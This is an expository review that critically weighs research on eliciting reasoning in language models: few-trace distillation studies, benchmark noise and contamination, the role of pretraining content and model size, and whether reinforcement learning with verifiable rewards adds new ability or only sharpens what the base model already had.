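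The experiment on the number of examples gives the hypothesis mixed support. Training on the best 400 problems from the pool raised the AIME24 score from 16.5% to 57.5%. With 800 problems it was 63.3%, and with 2,000 it was 69.6%. The MATH500 scores were 94.8%, 95.6% and 95.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first 400 examples, as one would expect of elicitation. But AIME24, the harder test, seemed to benefit from more examples after MATH500 had levelled off, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that difficulty doesn't affect how many examples a model needs. The results also suggest that adding examples helped even though the added traces had lower quality scores. The rise from 800 to 2,000 examples amounts to about two AIME24 problems, so some of it may be due to chance.

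### How large were the gains?

s1 and LIMO started from the same model, but s1 reports that it scored 26.7% on AIME24 before fine-tuning and LIMO reports 16.5%, a difference of three problems. Swapping these baselines would cut the gain in LIMO's first version from about 41 points to 30 and raise the gain in s1 from 23 points to 34.

Disagreements of this size are common on a 30-problem test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that their scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME24 score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on a test this small. The s1 team used a single run, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, while the LIMO team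 averaged four attempts at each problem. The jumps from around 20% to more than 50% are too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences in both papers could be.

LIMO's headline gain has a different problem, which is the model used for comparison. The paper's first version reported an average gain of 40.5 points across ten tests, compared with a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath. That fine-tuning had lowered the model's average from 49.9% to 32.3%. LIMO's gain over the model it started from was 22.9 points, so more than 17 points of the headline figure come from the damage done by the NuminaMath training.

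Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions made the model worse, while training on 817 long traces improved it. The NuminaMath solutions explain the steps but don't come from long-reasoning models like R1. The style of the solutions probably mattered more than their number, but this comparison provides little evidence about whether a few long traces are better than many long traces.

### What went into a thousand examples

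Reasoning traces are long, so the student got more help than the number of examples suggests. The s1K dataset contains well over ten megabytes of text, which is far from negligible on the program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, though much of the text would compress well because the student could already predict it.

Stronger models also did much of the example selection. If the original pool had ten million problems, a list identifying the chosen 800 would take up only about 1.5 kilobytes, but finding the right list took a lot of computation because a model that already reasoned well had to attempt each problem up to 32 times. The result is a set of problems near the limit of what that model could do, paired with solutions by it and other strong models. A developer with a thousand random problems and no strong reasoning model could not have produced this dataset.

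Many of the examples also resemble the tests. The s1 collection contained 890 problems from past AIME exams, and its selection procedure specially chose 384 questions from AIME, GPQA and MATH, the sources of all three tests the team reports. LIMO's initial pool contained AIME problems from before 2024. Both teams searched for overlapping text and removed questions that matched the tests, but such a search can miss a reworded problem. Even if no test questions leaked, training on past exams can teach a model their typical topics and tricks. The AIME24 gains are therefore stronger evidence of improvement on this kind of competition problem than of better reasoning in general.

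### Starting from a base model

Because both studies trained an instruction-tuned model, neither could show that the ability came from pretraining. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* that Qwen's instruction-tuned models have typically gone through reinforcement learning already. A few traces might be reviving what the model learned in that earlier post-training.

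Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by training the Qwen2.5-32B base model. They took all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one trace for each, and kept every trace, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. Training raised the model's AIME24 score, averaged over 32 runs, from 16.8% to 61.2%. Its score rose from 8.3% to 50.0% on AIME25 and from 1.9% to 34.6% on the 2025 HMMT, a high-school competition. The trained model also did better than three models that other teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

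This is stronger evidence than either original study provides. It shows that about a thousand traces can produce a large gain without earlier instruction tuning, and that elaborate selection isn't always necessary. The problems still suited the test, since they all came from earlier editions of AIME. But the model also improved from 34.9% to 60.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that AIME problems do little to prepare a student for.

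Hu and colleagues counted words in the solutions to see what the traces had changed. The base model usually worked through a problem in a fixed series of steps and rarely wrote words such as "wait", "maybe" or "alternatively". After training, the student used them often, in much the same pattern as R1. The distilled student also used a similar amount of mathematical vocabulary to one of the reinforcement-learning models. These results fit the idea that the traces mainly taught a way of working.

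When the researchers then blocked the student from producing these words, its AIME24 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still far above the base model's. The student sometimes expressed the same doubts and changes of approach in Chinese instead. With the block in place, GPT-4o counted fewer passages in which the student tried a new approach or questioned its own work, but still more than in the reinforcement-learning models' solutions. The student had therefore learned more than a few words. It is less clear whether this counts as elicitation, because the base model showed this behaviour so rarely.

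Giving the models more attempts doesn't show whether training added new ability either. With eight attempts per problem, the base model solved 46.9% of AIME24, less than the student solved on average with one attempt. On HMMT, it solved 10.0% with eight attempts, against 65.0% for the student. In a separate test of a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that its lead over its starting model on AIME24 grew from about 6 points with one attempt to more than 13 with ten. These gaps look like new ability, but eight or ten attempts are too few to rule out rare successes by the starting model.

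### Is less really more?

Both original studies suggest that training on a small, carefully chosen dataset can work as well as training on a very large one. The obvious comparison is DeepSeek's student, which started from the same base model that Hu and colleagues used and trained on 800,000 traces. The table shows results for 32-billion-parameter students without budget forcing. The scores come from different evaluations, so small differences mean little.

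| Student | Traces | Starting model | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, from Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 by Gemini | instruction-tuned | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| s1.1, from the same team | 1,000 by R1 | instruction-tuned | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| First version of *LIMO* | 817 by several models | instruction-tuned | 57.1% | 44.6% |
| Student of Hu and colleagues | 920 by R1 | base | 61.2% | 50.0% |
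| DeepSeek's student | 800,000 | base | 72.6% or 58.3% | 49.6% |

The s1 paper reports two different AIME24 scores for DeepSeek's student. The main comparison lists 72.6%, well ahead of every student trained on about a thousand traces, while an appendix lists 58.3%, about level with them. The AIME25 scores are better evidence for small datasets, because s1.1 and Hu and colleagues' student did as well as a model trained on roughly 800 times as many traces. AIME25 also took place after Qwen2.5 was released, so its problems can't have been in the pretraining data, though there are only 30 of them.

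Other results suggest that the teacher matters more than the number of traces. Muennighoff and colleagues list two students trained on 17,000 traces each. The student trained on R1's traces scored 63.3% on AIME24, while the one trained on traces from an early Qwen reasoning model scored 43.3%. The LIMO team fine-tuned its own starting model on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of 114,000 R1 traces covering mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and got 50.2%, well below the 63.3% from its 800 selected examples. The team suggests that the larger set lacked focus. It used its own training recipe for this comparison, so another recipe might have made better use of the larger set.

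Smaller students did better with more traces. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several 7-billion-parameter models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on AIME24. All were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 12.3%. The model trained on s1.1's thousand traces scored 19.0%, one trained on 17,000 traces scored 20.3%, and OpenThinker, trained on OpenThoughts-114k, scored 30.5%. OpenThinker2, a later version trained on a larger dataset, scored 53.0%. These datasets differ in more than size, and OpenThinker2 did worse than its predecessor on three of the six tests, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign that its developers had fitted the data too closely to particular benchmarks. Even so, these results don't suggest that a thousand traces are enough for a model of this size.

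The same thousand R1 traces thus added about 7 points on AIME24 to the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 points to the 32-billion-parameter one, though the two figures come from different evaluations. *LIMO* reports a similar pattern in a single experiment with its 800 examples. After training on them, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5% on AIME24, the 32-billion-parameter model 63.3%, and a 72-billion-parameter model 68.3%. A small set of traces seems to help a lot only when the student model is already strong.

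## What in pretraining decides how far a few traces can take a model?

If a few traces only bring out latent ability, the same traces should work on some base models and fail on others. The difference could come from the number of parameters, the amount of pretraining text, or what that text contained. The effects of these factors are hard to separate because developers tend to change several at once. LIMO, for example, compared two Qwen models that both had 32 billion parameters but whose pretraining differed in more than one way.

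### Twenty-nine traces

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* used far fewer traces than s1 or LIMO. Fine-tuning on 29 traces from DeepSeek R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse.

Training on the traces improved the small models' validation loss (the next-token loss on text outside the training set). They got better at predicting reasoning text but not at solving problems.

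One possible explanation is that fine-tuning can adjust more parameters in a large model, so the large model can absorb more from each trace. The researchers tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small correction to them. Most of the parameters are in large matrices that transform the model's activations. For a matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, the smallest kind of LoRA, called rank-1, uses

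$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}$$

where $a$ is a list of $N$ numbers and $b$ a list of $M$ numbers. A matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million entries, but its rank-1 correction has only 10,000. The correction can detect just one pattern in the matrix's input, and it responds by adding one fixed pattern to the output, more strongly the more of the first pattern is present.

Training a rank-1 LoRA with about 10 million parameters, 0.03% of the full model's count, still improved the 32-billion-parameter model substantially. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model can adjust more than 100 times as many parameters, so the large model's advantage doesn't come from having more parameters to train.

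Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the thousand R1 traces behind s1.1 by adding a rank-1 correction to each of 448 matrices. This raised its AIME24 score from 7 of 29 or 30 problems to about half, while full fine-tuning raised it to 60%. The corrections recovered 86% of the gain from full fine-tuning on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond. Ward and colleagues caution that training on a larger dataset may build mechanisms that their small correction doesn't contain.

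These results are good evidence that something in the larger model makes a small change effective, but they don't show that size itself is responsible. A model with 32 billion parameters uses about 20 times as much training compute as one with 1.5 billion trained on the same text. Comparing sizes within one model family therefore can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more compute.

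### Can more traces make up for a smaller model?

DeepSeek trained students of several sizes on the same 800,000 traces. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores for the Qwen students, where LiveCodeBench is a test made up of programming-contest problems:

| Parameters | Base model | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
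| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Small models can learn from long traces if they get enough of them. Even the smallest student did much better on AIME24 than GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. When each student made 64 attempts per problem and submitted its most common answer, the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter students both scored 83.3%. Much of the gap between those two on AIME24 therefore comes from how reliably they reach an answer.

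DeepSeek built the two smallest students on Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics, which gave them a head start in the subject. This may be why the 1.5-billion-parameter student is further behind in programming than in mathematics. But this specialisation probably doesn't fully explain the AIME24 scores, because OpenThinker2, built on a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, did almost as well as DeepSeek's student of that size.

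Training on more traces only partly makes up for using a smaller model, and it takes far more data. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student trained on nearly 900 times as many traces as Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student, yet did no better on AIME24.

A small model's performance may fall before it improves with more traces. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on increasing numbers of traces for competitive programming. Performance first fell, then rose faster than logarithmically with the number of traces. The poor results with 29 traces may therefore reflect the early part of such a curve. They show that small models can't make use of a few traces, but they don't rule out small models learning to reason from more.

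### Why strong teachers can be bad for small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared ten instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama students. They trained each student on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems, using either long traces from an early Qwen reasoning model or short solutions from an ordinary one. Averaged over five maths tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 73.0% with long traces and 59.3% with short solutions, but a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 27.0% with long traces and 34.2% with short solutions. In both families, students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, while those with 7 billion or more did better with long traces.

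The size of the teacher mattered too. A Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters scored 20.4% after learning from a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9% after learning from a 72-billion-parameter one. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 6.5 points higher with the larger teacher.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) gives two possible reasons why small models struggle. They may be bad at recognizing a failing line of reasoning and changing course, or they may lack information that further reasoning can't recover. Long traces could help with the first problem, but a student model that lacks the relevant mathematics may not be able to follow them.

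Li and colleagues found some evidence that missing knowledge is part of the problem. When they repeated the comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the disadvantage of long traces was much smaller than for the general model of the same size. This suggests that pretraining content can partly make up for size. The small students could also use some long traces if most of their training data was easier. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on one part long traces to four parts short solutions scored 45.9%, better than with either kind alone.

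On-policy distillation can run into a different mismatch. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four different teachers. The student's AIME25 score stayed near 2% throughout training with the strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, also trained with reinforcement learning, produced the best student.

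To find out why, the researchers subtracted the teacher's average token score on the student's incorrect attempts from its average on the correct ones. For the strongest teacher the result was negative, so it tended to score wrong solutions higher than right ones. The student did improve with the other teachers, so a student's failure to learn from one teacher is weak evidence that its pretraining left it without the ability.

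### Qwen and Llama

Llama models often do no better than much smaller Qwen models, so size is not decisive. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 58.2% after training on long traces, slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student at 59.2%. DeepSeek's students of the same sizes were also nearly tied on AIME24, with 70.0% for Llama and 69.7% for Qwen.

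In Li and colleagues' study, this could be partly because a Qwen model wrote the traces, which may have suited Qwen students better. That can't explain DeepSeek's results, since R1 comes from neither family. The families differ in architecture and in the amount and content of their pretraining, but there is some direct evidence that content matters.

That evidence comes from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but on a narrower selection of text that is closer to the post-training data. Developers often release the result as a base model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Wang and others in which Llama models went through mid-training on structured reasoning data. After reinforcement learning, they performed comparably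 to stronger Qwen models. The Llama models' architecture and size had not changed, so at least part of the difference between the two families must come from their training.

Zhang and colleagues trained small models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The data consisted of artificial arithmetic problems in different settings, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The same calculation can appear in any setting, and the number of operations determines how hard a problem is.

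During pretraining, the models practised problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, while any problems from a second setting had only two operations. The researchers varied the second setting's share of the pretraining data, then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on problems of up to 20 operations in both settings. When that share was 0% or 0.1%, the models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting. At 1% they succeeded, even on the hardest problems.

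Pretraining therefore didn't have to include long solutions in the new setting, only its basic elements. But 1% of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is about 100 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many as in all the s1K traces combined. The 1% threshold may also apply only to reinforcement learning, since a teacher's traces could introduce the new setting directly.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems much harder than any in pretraining. Mid-training helped most on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems benefited from spending more of the compute on reinforcement learning.

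### What later fine-tuning failed to recover

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested the effect of pretraining content on a larger scale. Working mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, they pretrained four models from scratch, each with 8 billion parameters and on 1 trillion tokens. One model, the baseline, had no special reasoning data. In the others, reasoning data made up 20% of the text:

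- One used a broad dataset of 336 billion tokens, covering mathematics, code, science and general reasoning, with solutions of uneven quality.
- Another used 1.2 million carefully selected examples with long traces by strong teachers.
- The last used both datasets together.

All four models were then fine-tuned. The table shows average scores, in percent, with the three reasoning-pretrained models fine-tuned on the long traces. The overall average also includes an instruction-following test.

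| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Overall | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data | standard | 26.6 | 34.5 | 20.9 | 7.1 |
| No reasoning data | twice as much | 34.0 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 14.6 |
| Long traces | standard | 37.3 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| Broad data | standard | 46.7 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 |
| Both | standard | 51.0 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 35.6 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't replace reasoning data in pretraining, because even with twice as much fine-tuning, the baseline remained behind the weakest of the other three models. But most of that gap was in code, since the baseline had almost caught up with that model in mathematics and was slightly ahead in science. It was much further behind the models trained on broad data.

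Doubling the fine-tuning may also have helped less than the table suggests. Elsewhere, the paper reports a baseline score of 29.9% after fine-tuning on the long traces, so the table's 26.6% appears to be an average over several fine-tuning datasets. Measured from 29.9%, the gain from doubling is about 4 points instead of 7.

A more serious objection is that the models didn't get the same total amount of reasoning data. A fifth of the 1 trillion pretraining tokens is 200 billion. The standard fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples of at most about 32,000 tokens each, so doubling it added fewer than 160 billion tokens, and probably far fewer. Some of the extra examples may also have been repeats, because the set of long traces has only 1.2 million. The experiment shows that a realistic amount of extra fine-tuning didn't close the gap, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning could never close it.

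The gap remained after reinforcement learning. In Akter and colleagues' experiments, the baseline scored 12.3% on AIME24, while the model pretrained on both datasets scored 45.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the difference was only 3.5 points.

The choice of fine-tuning data could outweigh the advantage from pretraining. The three reasoning-pretrained models averaged 32.3% in maths after fine-tuning on the broad dataset, while the baseline scored 42.8% after fine-tuning on the long traces. Good pretraining seems to raise how well a model can perform, but poor traces can leave it well below that level.

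One result closely fits the idea of a latent ability. Right after pretraining, the model trained on both datasets averaged 64.1%, the same as the model trained only on broad data. After identical fine-tuning, it was 4.3 points ahead. The long traces in its pretraining had made a difference that ordinary tests of the base model didn't detect. But the fine-tuning used the same long traces, so part of the advantage may simply come from training on them for longer.

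The effect of the amount of pretraining is harder to assess, because Akter and colleagues kept it fixed at 1 trillion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of parameters, on about 15 trillion. DeepSeek's student based on it scored 50.4% on AIME24, not far above the 45.2% of Akter and colleagues' best model. The comparison is rough because the two models had different post-training, but it suggests that a large share of reasoning data can make up for much less pretraining overall.

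### When the base model has already learned from a teacher

In Akter and colleagues' experiment, stronger models wrote the long traces in the pretraining data, so the base model had in effect already gone through some distillation. Part of the ability that fine-tuning later drew out therefore came from a teacher. A researcher who received only the finished base model might not know this and might describe its later improvement as pure elicitation.

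Something similar may be true of many recent base models. Akter and colleagues note that developers increasingly add reasoning data during mid-training but seldom describe it openly. Reasoning data can also get in by accident. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages that included many answers by OpenAI's models, and may have indirectly gained knowledge from them. It denies deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining, but acknowledges that the base model was trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces.

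This weakens R1-Zero as evidence that a model can learn to reason without a teacher, because its base model had already seen worked solutions, some of them written by other models. These solutions were probably not long traces like R1's, because the training data ended in July 2024 and OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, that September. R1-Zero could have learned mathematics and ordinary step-by-step working from them, more than the habit of rechecking at length.

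DeepSeek checked this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model from August 2024, which it chose because the model was too old to have been trained on reasoning models' traces. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME24, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on other models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, saw no meaningful improvement, and concluded that the base model needed to be larger. The Qwen2-Math result suggests that the right pretraining content can also help a small model improve through reinforcement learning. It also shows that a model can improve considerably without training on such traces, although its pretraining may still have included ordinary solutions by other models.

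## Does reinforcement learning only sharpen what the base model can already do?

According to the sharpening view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. This seems to describe short training runs on ordinary maths and programming problems quite well. But in controlled experiments, reinforcement learning has also taught models to combine known steps in ways they almost never had before, as long as the models could already occasionally solve some of the training problems.

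### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. For maths, they mostly used models that other researchers had trained on GSM8K and MATH problems, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The six maths tests ranged from school word problems to AIME24. They also tested programming models and a model that solves maths problems that include pictures.

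The pattern was similar throughout. The trained model was ahead with one attempt, but its lead shrank with more attempts, and the base model usually overtook it after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME24, a model trained with a more elaborate recipe started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model, but the base model still overtook it with enough attempts.

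The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. When Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME24 problems that the model seemed able to guess without working them out, the curves for the other 18 looked much the same.

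Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter base model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table shows scores in percent:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
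| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The often-quoted rise in pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% was measured on the training problems. On new problems, the same 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4. Most of the gain therefore came from familiarity with the 2,000 training problems, and training on so few may have caused some of the drop in pass@256.

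Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues treated the base model's pass@256 as a rough ceiling and measured how far each trained model's pass@1 fell below it. On the new problems, all six fell short by more than 40 points, so training had covered less than a third of the distance from the base model's pass@1 to that ceiling. If the ceiling is about right, current algorithms leave much of the base model's latent ability unused.

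The results are stronger evidence that RLVR failed to widen coverage than that it always narrows coverage. On MATH500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%). On the 821 new problems, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. These differences amount to a few problems.

The narrowing happens partly because a trained model's answers vary less. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model sample more randomly, to match the base model's variety, it did slightly better with many attempts but still did worse than the base model. Their claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning is less well supported, because it rests partly on the likelihood test on two problems.

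### Why training follows the easier problems

A problem affects RLVR training only if some of the model's attempts succeed and others fail, so training favours problems the model can already solve fairly often.

Suppose a model solves one problem once in 10,000 attempts and another 30% of the time, and training makes 8 attempts at a question each time it comes up. The chance of at least one success on the hard problem is

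$$1-(1-0.0001)^8 \approx 0.0008$$

or about 1 in 1,250. The easier problem produces a mix of right and wrong attempts 94% of the time, so it nearly always contributes to the update.

A rare success would have a strong effect. With one right attempt out of 8, the formula for R1-Zero's training gives that attempt a score of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. But a success may never occur during training. In Yue and colleagues' run of 450 steps, with 128 questions per step, each of the 2,000 problems came up about 29 times, for a total of roughly 230 attempts per problem. The chance that at least one of those attempts solves the hard problem is about 2%. The model made fewer attempts at each problem during training than the 256 allowed in the coverage test, so it is not surprising that it rarely learned to solve problems the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts.

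Meanwhile, updates from easier problems can make the rare solution rarer still. Kim and colleagues looked for this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model trained on the 7,500 MATH problems. They sorted the problems by how many of the base model's 256 attempts were correct. On training problems that the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, RLVR raised the success rate by 36.6 points. The gain was only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times and 0.5 points on those it had never solved.

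Of the MATH500 test questions that the model solved 65 to 128 times before training, 83% moved up to the most-often-solved group afterward. Of those it solved one to four times, 61% stayed in the same group and 17% were no longer solved at all. Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves performance on easier questions but worsens it on the hardest.

That conclusion may be a little too strong. The remaining 22% or so of the rarely solved questions moved up, and fewer than that dropped to zero. Some would be expected to drop to zero even without training, because a model that solves a question once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 256 if retested. The figures show clearly that hard questions gain little, but they are weaker evidence that training harms them.

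### What the theory says about rare solutions

A theoretical result gives some support to this explanation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much sampling a training algorithm needs when good answers are rare under the base model. They define a coverage coefficient, which compares the model one would like to end up with, $\pi^*$, to the base model:

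$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the largest factor by which training would have to raise the probability of any answer $y$ to any question $x$. If the desired model gives a particular solution half the time and the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least 5,000. Foster and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the number of samples any algorithm must draw in the worst case is at least on the order of

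$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. When that penalty is weak, the second term is very large and the coverage coefficient sets the cost.

A better algorithm can use far fewer reward checks, but it still has to draw the samples. Solutions that are rare under the base model can therefore be learned, but doing so takes many samples. The proof covers a simplified model, equivalent to a language model where training changes only the last layer. Ordinary RLVR usually changes all the layers, so the bound is a guide to what happens there but isn't proven to hold.

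Foster and colleagues also found a possible way to avoid the bound. Under extra assumptions, the work required by an algorithm that explores one step at a time depends on the rarity of each step rather than of the whole solution. In the earlier example of a model that gets each of twenty steps right half the time, training would only need to double the probability of getting each step right.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what pretraining has to achieve for later methods to work. They measure coverage by the share of a target model's answers that are at least $N$ times less likely under the pretrained model than under the target model. They prove that a small share is both necessary and sufficient for the success of Best-of-N, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, they say only that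 some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

They also show that ordinary pretraining loss can be a poor guide to this. In a graph-reasoning experiment, the model's predictions kept getting closer to the training data on average, while its coverage of rare but correct answers sometimes got worse. Two base models with the same loss could therefore respond quite differently to RLVR.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to change how often it produced a chosen piece of text, then training it with a reward for producing that text. A version that already produced the text 42.8% of the time learned successfully, but the unmodified model, with a measured rate of 0.00%, did not. In a related test, models fine-tuned on the correct derivation soon reached about 85% accuracy, while the unmodified model stalled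 near 10%. A few demonstrations can thus provide the initial successes that reinforcement learning needs.

### More than repeating correct answers

If RLVR only made a model's own correct answers more frequent, fine-tuning the model on those answers should have much the same effect. To test this, Kim and colleagues collected up to eight correct solutions per training problem from the 1.5-billion-parameter base model and fine-tuned the same model on them. They then repeated the experiment with solutions from the model's RLVR-trained version.

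| Model | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base model after training on its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Base model after training on the RLVR model's correct answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| RLVR model | 80.9% | 74.8% |

Training the model on its own correct answers barely improved its performance on new problems, while training it on the RLVR model's answers gave nearly the full benefit of RLVR. So the two sets of solutions must differ in some useful way, even though both reach the right result. The difference isn't obvious, because the RLVR model's solutions were not noticeably longer and didn't contain more words such as "wait".

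Kim and colleagues infer that RLVR produced good solutions that were absent from the base model's output, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. The base model may occasionally produce such solutions among many poorer ones that also happen to reach the right answer, and RLVR may have learned to prefer the good ones. That would still be sharpening, but more selective than reinforcing every solution that reached the right answer.

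*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling, a cruder kind of sharpening that favours solutions already likely under the base model. It chooses whole solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH500, power sampling raised the Qwen3-4B base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement.

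Power sampling is hard to do on long solutions, which may have hurt the AIME results. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more of them ended in repetition. The method also never checks whether an answer is right, so its failure doesn't rule out sharpening in the sense of making correct answers more likely.

Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write each solution, but replaced its next token with the RLVR model's wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. Only about 4% of tokens were replaced. On 120 AIME problems, the replacements raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly matching the RLVR model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RLVR model does, raised the score to 13.2%.

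These results fit the idea that the base model has most of the skills but makes poor choices at certain points. But solutions average 6,200 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per solution. The base model might often produce any one of these tokens, but it would rarely produce most of them in the same solution. Whether that counts as latent ability again depends on whether one judges the individual steps or the whole solution.

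With 256 attempts each, the mixed method also solved more problems (67.5%) than the RLVR model (61.4%). It kept more of the base model's variety while gaining most of the accuracy. The lost coverage that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be a side effect of current training methods rather than an unavoidable result of higher accuracy. However, the mixed method is more useful as an experiment than as a practical tool because it has to run both models for every token.

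### Can reinforcement learning combine known skills?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RLVR can create a new skill out of old ones. They invented functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16, so that pretraining couldn't have covered them. For example, if one function reverses a string and another repeats it, applying them in that order turns "abc" into "cba" and then "cbacba".

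According to the walk-through *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which shares the paper's title, the model first learned each function separately, with its definition in the prompt. The researchers then removed the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning. Training on single functions didn't teach it to combine them. But when some of the training problems combined two functions, its performance rose sharply, including on problems with more functions than it had seen in training. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at combined problems didn't produce this generalization.

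The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player must use arithmetic to reach a target from a given set of numbers. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that already knew the basics of Countdown did better at it after learning to combine string functions, although it had never practised harder Countdown problems with reinforcement learning.

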